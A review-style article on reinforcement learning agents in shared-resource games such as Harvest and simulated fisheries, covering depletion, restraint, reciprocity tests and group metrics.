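# Reinforcement learning agents in common-pool resource dilemmas: reciprocity, restraint and the comparison with people

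## Shared resources, learning agents and what would count as reciprocity

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing land and irrigation systems are the usual examples. Since about 2017, artificial intelligence researchers have built small simulated versions and trained groups of software agents to harvest them, partly to model human behaviour and partly to find out what makes learning programs cooperate. The agents learn through deep reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. The groups often exhaust the resource. When they do not, the reasons are much more varied than the word "cooperation" suggests.

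### The economics of a shared stock

A renewable resource has a stock, such as the fish in the sea, and a flow, which is the regrowth that users can harvest. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that the size of the flow depends on the state of the stock, so over-harvesting today lowers what anyone can take later. A user who takes extra fish keeps all of them but bears only a share of the later loss.

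The classical prediction is that people will over-use a shared resource. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries to the sea's resources yielding no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of harvesting. A hypothetical fishery shows how free entry eliminates this surplus. With n boats at sea, each boat catches 20 − n tonnes, and running a boat costs the equivalent of 4 tonnes. With eight boats, each catches 12 tonnes and clears 8, for a total surplus of 64, the maximum possible. A ninth boat would still clear 7 tonnes, so its owner joins, although this reduces the catch of each of the other eight by 1 tonne, a combined loss of 8. Boats keep entering until there are sixteen, each catching 4 tonnes and clearing nothing. Their total catch is 64 tonnes, compared with 96 for eight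 boats.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the argument its familiar form. On a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly +1, while his share of the overgrazing damage is only a fraction of −1 because all the herdsmen share it. Each therefore keeps adding animals. Taken literally, these figures leave the group about even, so it helps to write the total damage from one added animal as c and the number of herdsmen as N. The owner gains when c/N is less than 1, and the group loses when c is more than 1. There is therefore a commons dilemma whenever c is between 1 and N, a range that widens as users join. One far-sighted herdsman cannot save the pasture by holding back alone, and he would forgo the gain while still sharing the damage the others do.

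Many real communities avoid this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared field studies of fisheries and irrigation systems and found that users had often made their own rules. For example, 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how. These findings conflict with Hardin less than they seem to, because his pasture has no rules of entry, while the self-organised groups in Ostrom's comparison all distinguished users from outsiders. In laboratory versions of the problem, too, strangers who cannot communicate over-harvest much as the theory predicts.

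Harvesting from a common pool differs from providing a public good, which everyone can use without using it up. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines the two kinds of dilemma and studies one simulated game of each. In a public goods dilemma, an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares, whereas in a commons dilemma, an individual is tempted by a personal benefit that depletes what everyone shares. Harvest is the commons game, in which agents collect apples that regrow faster where more apples stand nearby. Clean Up is the public goods game, in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. The clean water is the public good in Clean Up, and the apples can still be used up. An agent that does nothing is therefore a free-rider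 in Clean Up but appears cooperative in Harvest.

### How one agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, selects an action and receives a numerical reward at each time step. In the version of Harvest that Perolat and colleagues built, the observation is a small coloured image of the squares around the agent, reaching twenty squares ahead and ten to either side. The agent has eight actions: four moves, two turns, standing still, and firing a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. It earns rewards by collecting apples. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the game resets.

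A policy is a rule that assigns to each observation a probability for each action. Training searches for a policy with a high discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Perolat and colleagues use 0.99, so an apple 69 steps away counts for half an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away for less than a hundredth. At 0.9, an apple about seven steps away would count for half. An agent may therefore strip a patch because the regrowth is too far ahead to matter, even when there is no social dilemma. However, a single agent, alone on a small map, did learn to harvest sustainably by this method, so discounting did not prevent restraint in that case.

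The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning refers to a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input (here the image) into outputs (here one number for each action). The network learns through many small changes to its weights. Its input limits what the agent's behaviour can depend on. In Perolat and colleagues' model, the policy depends only on the current view, where every other agent appears in the same red. The agent therefore cannot treat a neighbour differently for having stripped a patch a hundred steps earlier. It can respond only to traces that are still visible.

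### Many learners in one world

The standard model for several agents is a partially observed Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each of N agents, a set of actions, a reward function and an observation function that gives the agent a limited view of the state. All agents act at once. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward, which may depend on what everyone did. "Markov" means that earlier history matters only through the present state. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for games of this type in which individual and group gain conflict. They argued that "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole courses of behaviour, often as a matter of degree, rather than single movements on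 the grid.

The simplest way to train agents in such a game is to let each learn alone. A self-interested independent learner trains only on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are also learning, which violates an assumption of single-agent methods. Leibo and colleagues accept this problem because their aim is to describe what social effects follow when each agent uses a given learning rule. They describe the independence assumption as a kind of bounded rationality, since no agent reasons about how another learns.

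Value-based learning estimates how good each action is. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a after observation o, and a deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that computes this estimate. After an action that yields reward r and leads to observation o′, the rule is

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ],

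where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α is a small step size. If the old estimate was 5, the agent has just collected an apple worth 1, and the best next action has an estimate of 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the estimate moves a little way up towards it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, so as to keep exploring; in Leibo and colleagues' experiments the random share falls from all actions to a tenth. The updates draw on a store of past experience, from which the program steadily discards the oldest entries. The store lets the network follow changes in the other agents' behaviour, with some delay.

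Policy-gradient learning adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Hughes and colleagues use asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which one part of the network, the actor, outputs the policy and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation. After a few steps, the program adds the reward received to the critic's estimate for the new situation, then subtracts the critic's earlier estimate. The result is the advantage. If it is positive, the weights shift to make the action more probable, and if it is negative, they shift to make it less probable. "Asynchronous" refers to the 24 copies of each agent that play in separate copies of the game and send in their adjustments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which appears in several later experiments, belongs to the same family and is designed to keep each change to the policy small.

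### Survival, restraint and reciprocity

Whether agents have learned to cooperate involves three separate questions: whether the stock survives, whether an agent restrains itself, and whether its restraint depends on what others do. A healthy stock at the end of an episode directly answers only the first question.

The test for survival measures only the resource, either by counting the apples through the episode or by using a stand-in such as the average time at which rewards arrive, so the result implies nothing about conduct. Suppose a lake of 100 fish can replace up to ten a day, and two anglers fish it from dawn to dusk and keep everything they hook, which with their tackle is never more than four fish each per day. The lake stays full, although neither angler has left a fish they could have caught or taken any notice of the other. If each then gets a net that lands twenty a day, the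 lake is empty within the week, although their attitude to it has not changed. Hardin likewise grants that war, poaching and disease could keep herds below the capacity of his pasture for centuries. In Perolat and colleagues' simulations, the apples stay plentiful at the start of training because the agents still move at random and are bad at collecting them.

Restraint means taking less than one could now so that the stock can regrow. To test for it, researchers can place an agent within reach of an apple whose removal would slow or stop regrowth, with nobody in the way, and see whether the agent leaves it. They also need a second trial in which harvesting does no harm, to check that the same agent collects promptly there, because a slow or lost agent would otherwise pass. Hughes and colleagues used a similar criterion to create cooperators for Harvest, altering the game so that certain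 agents could not gather apples in sparse areas. Those agents show what restrained harvesting looks like, but they are not restraining themselves because the game prevents them from taking the apples.

Reciprocity is behaviour that depends on how others behaved. A reciprocator answers restraint with restraint, and over-harvesting with over-harvesting or punishment. Experimenters who study human groups measure a form called conditional cooperation, which means contributing more, or harvesting less, when others do. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) gives the strict version, cooperation if and only if others cooperate, with tit-for-tat as the standard example. Tit-for-tat is a rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Leibo and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.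 If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Tit-for-tat gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate because its own cooperation depends on what the partner does. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat receives 3 per round, for a discounted total of 30. Permanent defection yields 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 13, and alternating between the two moves yields about 21. With these payoffs, cooperation is the best reply for any discount factor above one third. Against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, permanent defection would yield 40, so general kindness would not give a selfish player the same reason to cooperate.

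In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) adopt four features that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used to explain tit-for-tat's success in computer tournaments: it starts by cooperating, is easy to understand, retaliates and forgives. They add that the response has to come within the episode, because a partner cannot learn from a reaction that arrives only after many games. To check this, they trained agents that only imitated another's policy over many episodes, and found that this was not enough to produce cooperation.

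To test for reciprocity, one therefore stops the agent's learning, changes the partner's behaviour and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes before the episode ends. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, ran this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma by playing each trained agent against a partner that always defects and one that always cooperates, then comparing the number of times the agent defected over ten rounds. Tit-for-tat would defect nine times against the first partner and never against the second. In one comparison, Baker counts a policy as reciprocal if the difference is at least one, which is a lenient threshold. An unconditional cooperator rightly fails the test because it never defects against either partner.

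The test is more complicated with a shared resource than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a greedy partner also depletes the stock. An agent that grabs or fights whenever apples are scarce will seem to retaliate, even though it would do the same if the apples had disappeared for any other reason. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the same apples disappear without a partner taking them. Only a difference in how the agent acts between the two conditions is evidence that it responds to its partner's conduct.

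Reciprocity is also harder with more players. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, limit their work to two players because reciprocity is unambiguous there. If one player defects, the other knows who did it and can punish that player. Among a dozen harvesters, a bare patch does not show who stripped it, and an agent that responds by over-harvesting punishes those who held back as well as those who took too much.

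## The Harvest game and when leaving an apple pays

Harvest is a grid game that Perolat and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that other groups have since altered in many ways. In it, a patch stripped of all its apples stays bare. The rules are simple enough to work out roughly when an agent gains by leaving an apple unpicked, which depends mostly on how many others are picking.

### The rules

The map is a walled rectangular grid. Apples can grow on some squares, and in the main experiments twelve agents move among them. Each agent has the view and the eight actions described earlier, and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it steps onto. The time-out beam, which removes an agent for 25 steps, is five squares wide. (The appendix says the beam is 20 squares long, although the main training run used 10.) A hit doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but the target misses whatever it could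 have picked during those 25 steps, and the agent that fired has spent time chasing and aiming. The reset after 1,000 steps restores every patch.

Apples regrow as the episode goes on. Each empty site has its own chance of producing a new apple at each step, which depends only on how many apples still stand within two squares of it:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
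| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

Twelve other squares lie within that distance. A new apple takes a hundred steps on average to appear at an empty site with one apple nearby, and ten steps at a site with five nearby. Picking an apple therefore slows regrowth around it, and picking the last one in an isolated patch ends regrowth there for the rest of the episode.

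### The last apple

Suppose one apple remains in such a patch, with k empty sites in range of it. An agent standing beside it can take it for a reward of 1, and the patch is finished. Alternatively it can leave that apple alone and pick only what grows back. Each site then yields 0.01 apples per step on average, and at a discount factor of 0.99 this stream is worth

0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.01 × 99 = 0.99.

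The k sites together are worth 0.99k, so a lone agent does better to leave the apple once k is 2 (1.98 against 1). If n agents share the regrowth equally, each gets 0.99k/n, while whoever takes the apple gets 1. With 12 agents, k would have to be 13 for each to do better by leaving the apple, but only 12 sites are in range. With 11 agents, k has to be 12, which requires a patch where all 12 surrounding squares bear apples.

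For the group as a whole, two sites are enough to make leaving an apple worthwhile, whatever n is. The condition is the same as for Hardin's herdsmen, with 0.99k as the total damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, each site is worth only 0.09, so even a lone agent would need all twelve.

The calculation is crude, and its simplifications don't all bias the result in the same direction. It values every site at the slowest growth rate, but apples grow back faster as a patch refills after the agents leave it alone for a while. At the top rate of 0.1, a site would be worth 9.9 apples, and two sites would be enough even for twelve agents. A patch reaches that rate only when it has several apples at once, which requires every agent to hold off. The real threshold for twelve agents is therefore somewhere between 2 and 13 sites, depending on what the others do.

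An agent that leaves an apple can also come back for it later. By waiting one step, it loses a hundredth of the apple's value and gains 0.0099k/n, so the threshold is the same as before. The option matters mainly near the end of an episode, when a well-informed agent would clear the patch at the last moment. Perolat and colleagues' agents do not see a clock, so they could not time this precisely.

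The more serious omission is that another agent may take the apple first. With two agents and twelve empty sites, sharing the regrowth would be worth almost six apples to each. Even so, if the chance that the other agent takes the apple is more than about one in twenty at each step, an agent does better to take it now. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of test games that includes Harvest, describes how an agent on its own has no reason to eat the last apple until the episode is nearly over, whereas an agent among others has a reason to eat it before they do. An agent may therefore strip a patch out of distrust, even if it would have left the apple for a partner who did the same.

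### Measuring what a group does

An agent's own reward is a poor guide to how the group is faring, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the whole group. Let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i over an episode of T steps with N agents, and let tᵢ be the average step at which agent i collects a reward. Averaged over episodes, the measures are:

- Efficiency: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T
- Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)
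- Sustainability: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N
- Peace: P = (NT − steps that agents spend in time-out, added over all agents) / T

Suppose twelve agents clear the whole map in the first hundred steps, collecting twenty apples each, and then have nothing left to eat. Equality is 1 and peace is 12, both the maximum. Only sustainability, at about 50, shows that the apples ran out early. Efficiency is 0.24 apples per step, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many apples the map could have yielded.

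Efficiency doesn't measure how the apples are divided among the players. It also has to be compared carefully across papers, because Perolat and colleagues describe it in words as an average over players, while their formula divides the group's total by the number of steps. In versions of the game with fines, efficiency can fall even when the agents eat as many apples as before, so Hughes and colleagues plot the number of apples eaten separately from the group's reward.

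Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If one of twelve agents takes everything, the score is 1/12, not 0. The score is high even when all agents are equally poor, and it can be low whether the same agent wins every episode or a different one wins each time. Fines can make total reward negative, in which case the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

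Comparing raw rewards can also mislead when agents are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and the partner three, so he looks like the one who made the sacrifice. The paper proposes measuring each agent's reward relative to that agent's own range of possible rewards before comparing agents.

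Sustainability is the easiest measure to misread. A steady harvest through 1,000 steps scores about 500, not 1,000. Each agent counts equally however much it eats, so an agent that picks one apple at step 900 adds as much to the score as one that picks two hundred at an average step of 900. A group that held back for most of the episode and then destroyed every patch would score very well. Most importantly for the question of restraint, the score depends on when apples are eaten and does not show why any were left. *Gossip Agents* (2026), describing the earlier training results, attributes sustainability in Harvest to agents shutting out competitors rather than holding back voluntarily.

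*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) uses "sustainability" for a different quantity. Its "Sustainability Index" for Harvest is the group's total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. The index does not include time, so a group that emptied the map quickly and shared the apples evenly could score higher than one that kept its patches alive but harvested less.

Peace is the average number of agents in play. One hit removes 25 agent-steps, so a score of 11 out of 12 corresponds to forty hits in an episode. Missed shots do not lower the score. Successful threats do not lower it either, so peace is at its maximum if every agent keeps away from a well-defended patch. A low score could come from agents driving off greedy neighbours or from agents robbing restrained ones, and only the former could be reciprocity.

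*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still reports all four of these measures for a twelve-agent Harvest. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a more direct measure in *SocialJax*, the number of apples left on the map. They acknowledge that agents who pick nothing score highly on it. In their open version of Harvest, agents trained to favour the rewards of others left about 38 apples and earned a return of about 255, while agents trained on the group's total reward left only 24 and earned 420.

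### Is the game a dilemma?

The last-apple calculation suggests a conflict between individual and group, but the game has too many possible positions for anyone to write down the full payoffs of "restraint" and "greed", so researchers estimate them by simulation. They choose one policy to represent cooperation and another to represent defection, run the game with every possible mix of the two, and record the average reward of each type. They plot the results in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows the number of other agents that cooperate, and the two curves show an agent's average reward for cooperating and for defecting.

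In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each curve has only two points. If the partner defects, a player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the partner cooperates, the player earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. The defection curve is always higher, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 each, to mutual defection, which earns them 1 each.

Hughes and colleagues turn this picture into a definition. Each player must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when defectors exploit its cooperation. Players must also be tempted to defect by "fear", "greed" or, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both. Fear means that defecting brings a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when most others cooperate.

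The only motive to defect in Harvest may be fear that others will defect. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on the group's total reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. On all three of their Harvest maps, an agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected, but better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. On the open map, a single defector did severe damage, typically by eating the last apple of a patch. If this is right, universal restraint could sustain itself once established, and the difficulty is in establishing it and trusting that nobody will defect.

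That conclusion calls for caution. The defectors in the test learned to harvest among other greedy agents, and they ruin the patches they depend on. A defector that took a little more than its share and always left the last apple might well profit among cooperators, but the diagram doesn't include such a policy. It also doesn't include any agent chosen because it reciprocates. A Schelling diagram can show that two given policies create a dilemma, but this doesn't rule out another policy that resolves it.

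The two policies can also represent behaviours other than cooperation and defection. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams for fast against slow agents, patient against impatient ones, and agents that fire the beam against agents that do not. In the last case, late in training, firing earned an individual agent more reward whatever the others did, but the group did best with a mixture, which the paper puts at seven non-firing agents out of twelve. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, thought six looked higher on the graph, which suggests that the curves cannot be read that precisely.

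### Fines in place of time-outs

In laboratory experiments with people, participants could pay a fee to reduce another participant's score. Perolat and colleagues replaced this with the time-out beam, which they argued was more realistic because it acts within the game and not only on the scores. The same reviewer questioned whether the beam was more than a different set of incentives and wanted to see the two punishments compared.

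Hughes and colleagues went back to fines. In their Harvest, with five agents, a successful shot takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Using fines instead of time-outs changes how to interpret a healthy stock of apples. A time-out removes a harvester, which reduces picking even if no agent changes its behaviour. A fined agent can keep picking, so if fines preserve the apples, it must be because agents have learned to act differently.

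The regrowth rates also changed, which altered the strength of the dilemma. The table applies the last-apple calculation to three versions, all with a discount factor of 0.99. The last two columns give the number of empty sites needed to make leaving the apple worthwhile, first for an agent alone and then for an agent in a full group that shares equally. Every version has twelve sites in range.

| Version | Agents | Regrowth per step with 1, 2, 3 and 5 apples nearby | Sites needed, alone | Sites needed, full group |
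|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 2 | 13 |
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | 0.005, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 | 3 | 11 |
| Agapiou and colleagues | 7 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.025 | 11 | 71 |

The figures rank the versions by how little an agent can expect to gain from leaving a last apple, but they do not predict behaviour. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on the Melting Pot version, adding them one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the harvest going, but it collapsed with groups of five to seven. More users made restraint harder, as the division by n implies. But by the rough count even two agents would need 21 sites, and they managed with far fewer, presumably because the count leaves out the faster growth of a recovering patch. A result from one version of Harvest may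 therefore not hold in another, even when the maps look alike.

### Walls and separate patches

If one agent can keep the others out of a patch, n falls to 1 for that patch and the agent gains by looking after it. Perolat and colleagues varied how easy it is to keep others out by building three maps with identical apples. In the first, walls enclose each region and leave a single entrance. The second has two extra entrances to each region, and the third has no inner walls. A fourth map has a richer region in one corner.

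Melting Pot turned the idea into three standard games. Commons Harvest: Open has no inner walls, and a patch survives only if no one takes its last apple. In Closed, the apples grow in rooms that one agent can defend. In Partnership, each room has two entrances, so two agents must guard it together and trust each other not to over-harvest. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents in Closed could in principle take turns instead of excluding one another, which would be just as productive and less unequal, but they have never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

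### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may adapt so closely to one another that they fail to cooperate with anyone else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for this. Researchers first train their agents on the substrate, which is the physical game with its map and rules, for as long as they like and by any method. They then place the trained agents, called the focal population, among a background population of bots that those agents have never encountered. The agents stop learning during the test, and the score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

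In "resident" mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test shows whether their way of behaving together holds up with a few unfamiliar agents present. In "visitor" mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to how the others behave. A third mode fills every place with copies of one policy to show what would happen if every agent followed it.

In both scenarios for the open version of Harvest, five focal agents meet two bots that over-harvest. The bots in one scenario are quick to fire, while those in the other never fire because their trainers penalised them for it. Agapiou and colleagues describe the good solution as harvesting sustainably while using the beam to keep the bots off the patches, so the scenarios test restraint and defence together. None of the scenarios they describe for the three Harvest games includes a bot that holds back only if others do, although their Clean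 Up scenarios have several such bots, which clean the river once enough others are cleaning. A high score in Harvest is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity. The score also does not measure fairness, since the average stays the same when one focal agent takes another's share, or harm to the bots, for which the designers suggest a separate measure.

### Faster versions and numerical fisheries

Training in these games takes hundreds of millions of steps, which long limited how many conditions a small laboratory could compare. SocialJax rewrites nine of them, including the three Harvest maps, in JAX, a programming library for graphics processors. A single copy of Harvest runs more slowly there than in Melting Pot, at about 1,200 steps per second against 3,700, but 4,096 copies running in parallel reach a combined 790,000 or so. Guo and colleagues report that training is at least fifty times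 faster overall. Their agents receive an 11-by-11 grid of numbers identifying nearby objects instead of a coloured image, so they do not have to learn to recognise objects before learning to harvest.

Other researchers drop the map altogether. In the fishery of Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, the stock is a single number s and each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. With total effort E, and with S for the level at which an unfished stock settles, the catch is E × s/(2S), up to the whole stock. (Above 2S the catch per unit of effort stops rising.) Agents divide the catch in proportion to effort. The x fish that remain then grow to

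x · exp(r(1 − x/S)),

where r is the growth rate. A small remnant multiplies by nearly exp(r) in a round, and a stock at S stays where it is.

This model shows when a stock's survival is not evidence that the agents held back. Suppose 64 agents fish at a maximum effort of 1 each, with r = 1, starting from an unfished stock. The first catch is 32, so if S is 32 or less, the fish are gone after one round. If S is above about 51, the stock survives even if every agent always fishes at full effort, because when few fish remain, they reproduce faster than the fleet catches them. Danassis and colleagues call these thresholds the limit of immediate depletion and the limit of sustainable harvesting. Even above the upper limit, full effort can keep the stock so low that everybody catches little.

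When the resource is just a number, there are no walls or corridors, so agents cannot guard a territory. What they can know about one another varies more. The agents studied by Danassis and colleagues see only their own past efforts and rewards, not the stock or the other boats, so they cannot respond to what a particular neighbour does. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, is a setting of public visibility. Between 4 and 20 agents each declare a catch of 0 to 100 from an initial stock of 3,000, and the fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 fish remain after a harvest. Twenty agents asking for the maximum would take two-thirds of the stock in the first round. Where agents can see who asked for what, they can tell who depleted the stock, which removes one obstacle to reciprocity.

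## What self-interested learners do: depletion, conflict and exclusion

Groups of agents that learn only from their own harvest usually deplete the shared resource. In the original Harvest experiment, the apples later recovered, but mainly because the agents had learned to disable one another. Later researchers have reproduced the collapse far more often than the recovery.

### Conflict without a stock to lose

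The time-out beam comes from Gathering, an earlier game from the same laboratory, DeepMind. Two agents roam a shared world collecting apples, and either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other (DeepMind, 2017). Firing brings no reward in itself. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents on versions with more or fewer apples. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful.

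Apples in Gathering grow back after a fixed interval however many the agents take, so agents can't deplete the resource and compete only over who gets the apples. An agent that shoots a rival loses a little time now but gains apples later, so an agent indifferent to the future would have no reason to shoot. Valuing future rewards can therefore give an agent a reason to remove rivals as well as to spare apples, and agents in Harvest can do both.

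### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues began with the lone agent mentioned earlier. Its map was so small that an agent moving at random would sometimes eat every apple, but the learning agent's returns rose steadily in training, and it learned a route close to the best possible one. A lone agent that ruins a patch bears all of the later loss, so it can always do better by harvesting less greedily.

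They then put twelve deep Q-network (DQN) agents on a larger open map, whose resources one agent could not deplete alone but several easily could. The group went through three phases, which they called naivety, tragedy and maturity.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wander and eat the apples they come across. Apples stay dense, and the group's efficiency is close to its peak. The agents find no benefit in the beam and soon stop using it. They also learn to head for the denser patches, and the sustainability score is already falling.

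Around episode 900, the number of apples the agents collect drops sharply. Every agent now harvests as fast as it can, and the patches have no time to recover. In a recorded game after 1,100 episodes of training, the map is bare by about step 500. At the low point, the agents collect fewer than half as many apples per episode as they did when they moved at random, although each has become much better at harvesting.

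The recovery starts at about episode 1,500, when the agents begin to attack each other. When hardly any apples remain, they learn that hitting a neighbour stops it from taking an apple they could take themselves. They later fire when apples are less scarce too, and peace declines steadily. Meanwhile, efficiency and sustainability rise until they slightly exceed their starting levels. In a recorded game after 3,900 episodes, the apples last to the end.

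Perolat and colleagues explain this by the time-outs, which leave fewer agents harvesting at any one time. A time-out lasts 25 steps. If each active agent also hit another once every 25 steps on average, half the group would be in time-out at any moment, leaving six agents to harvest a map built for twelve.

A control run supports the explanation. With the beam disabled throughout training, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, and the final sustainability score was considerably lower. It is less clear how regularly the three phases occur, because the published paper by Perolat and colleagues does not give the number of runs averaged in the training curves, although a reviewer asked for it.

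### Territories and walls

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent took over part of the map, drove the others out and kept a healthy stock of apples inside. It moved over a smaller area than the unarmed agents but collected more apples. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. This pattern appeared in several runs with different random starting points.

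The armed agent shows restraint within its territory, leaving some apples that it could eat. Economists would expect this from an owner, because only the owner benefits when the apples grow back.

When every agent could fire, harvests were more unequal on maps whose walls made it easier to keep others out of a region. On the map with a single entrance to each region, the first agent to learn to guard one took the largest share of the apples for a long time, although the others eventually caught up. On the map where one region was also richer than the rest, the others never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no inner walls, the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes had no lasting advantage.

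The agents started with equal skill and greed, so inequality depended on the map and on which of them happened to learn first.

### What the recovery consists of

Time-outs reduce pressure on the apple stock but give agents no better reason to leave an apple unpicked. If the twelve agents hit one another equally often, each can still expect only a twelfth of the regrowth, so its incentive to take the last apple barely changes. Ownership does change that incentive, but only for the owner, whose restraint protects its own future harvest and doesn't help the excluded agents.

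The firing isn't reciprocity either, because these agents have no record of who over-harvested. The timing doesn't fit, since punishment for greed should become rarer as over-harvesting subsides, but the firing increased as the apples recovered.

A weaker form of deterrence is still possible. Agents that harvest from a nearly bare patch may be hit more often and might learn to avoid such patches, even if no shooter is reacting to how others behave. The control run does not rule this out, because its agents never had a beam. A better test would be to train agents with the beam, then turn off both the beam and learning, and see whether they still leave the last apples alone.

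The fighting also creates a dilemma. Late in training, an agent got higher returns by firing no matter what the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to fire. But in the Schelling diagram described earlier, the group did best with about seven peaceful agents. Once more than five were peaceful, one more peaceful agent raised the returns of those that fired and lowered the returns of the other peaceful agents. Early in training, after 500 episodes, one more peaceful agent lowered everybody's returns.

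Perolat and colleagues argue that people who manage a commons bargain, build consensus, think about one another's thoughts and appeal to officials, while these agents can do none of those things and still sometimes reach a lasting harvest. Other organisms also solve such problems, and Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error alone may sometimes be enough for effective use of a shared resource. They do not present this as kindness. Their conclusion is sound if "effective use" means that the apples last and the group eats well. It would not be sound as a claim about cooperation, and the territories, which they compare with those in real fisheries, left the agents outside them worse off. A reviewer also doubted that a model without negotiation could support conclusions about human cognition.

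### Collapse is easier to reproduce than recovery

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) report the most direct replication in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*. With DQN agents, they found the same collapse and recovery, though they show only a single run and note that DQN took many more training steps to settle than newer methods need. When they trained agents on the same reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the apple stock collapsed and did not recover, even with longer training or other algorithm settings.

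Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data each method learns from. PPO uses only the games the agents have just played, so once every agent strips the map, the agents rarely see what a full patch would yield. A DQN agent also learns from a store of older games, some from before the collapse. In the same study, PPO agents escaped the collapse when they trained on a learned reward that favoured good group outcomes, so the algorithm can produce sustainable harvesting.

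The suggestion is plausible, but one DQN run cannot establish it, and results from a different commons suggest the opposite. In the numerical fishery of Danassis and colleagues, PPO agents kept the stock alive in many settings. Agents trained by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which like DQN reuses stored experience, did not do so in any setting. Danassis and colleagues suspect that PPO's limit on the size of each policy change prevented disastrous jumps. If so, the fishery agents benefited from small policy changes rather than from the reused experience that may have helped in Harvest, and neither is a general remedy.

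Caftory and colleagues describe the mature phase as one in which agents adopt more sustainable ways of harvesting, but Perolat and colleagues attributed it to agents removing one another. If the DQN agents in the new run also recovered by fighting, the question is why the PPO agents did not learn to fight, and the comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is better at restraint.

Other PPO experiments also ended in depletion. Guo and colleagues trained agents on their own rewards in the three Melting Pot versions of Harvest and compared them with agents trained on the group's total reward. On the open map, the selfish agents earned a return of 67 and left about one apple, while the group-reward agents earned 420.

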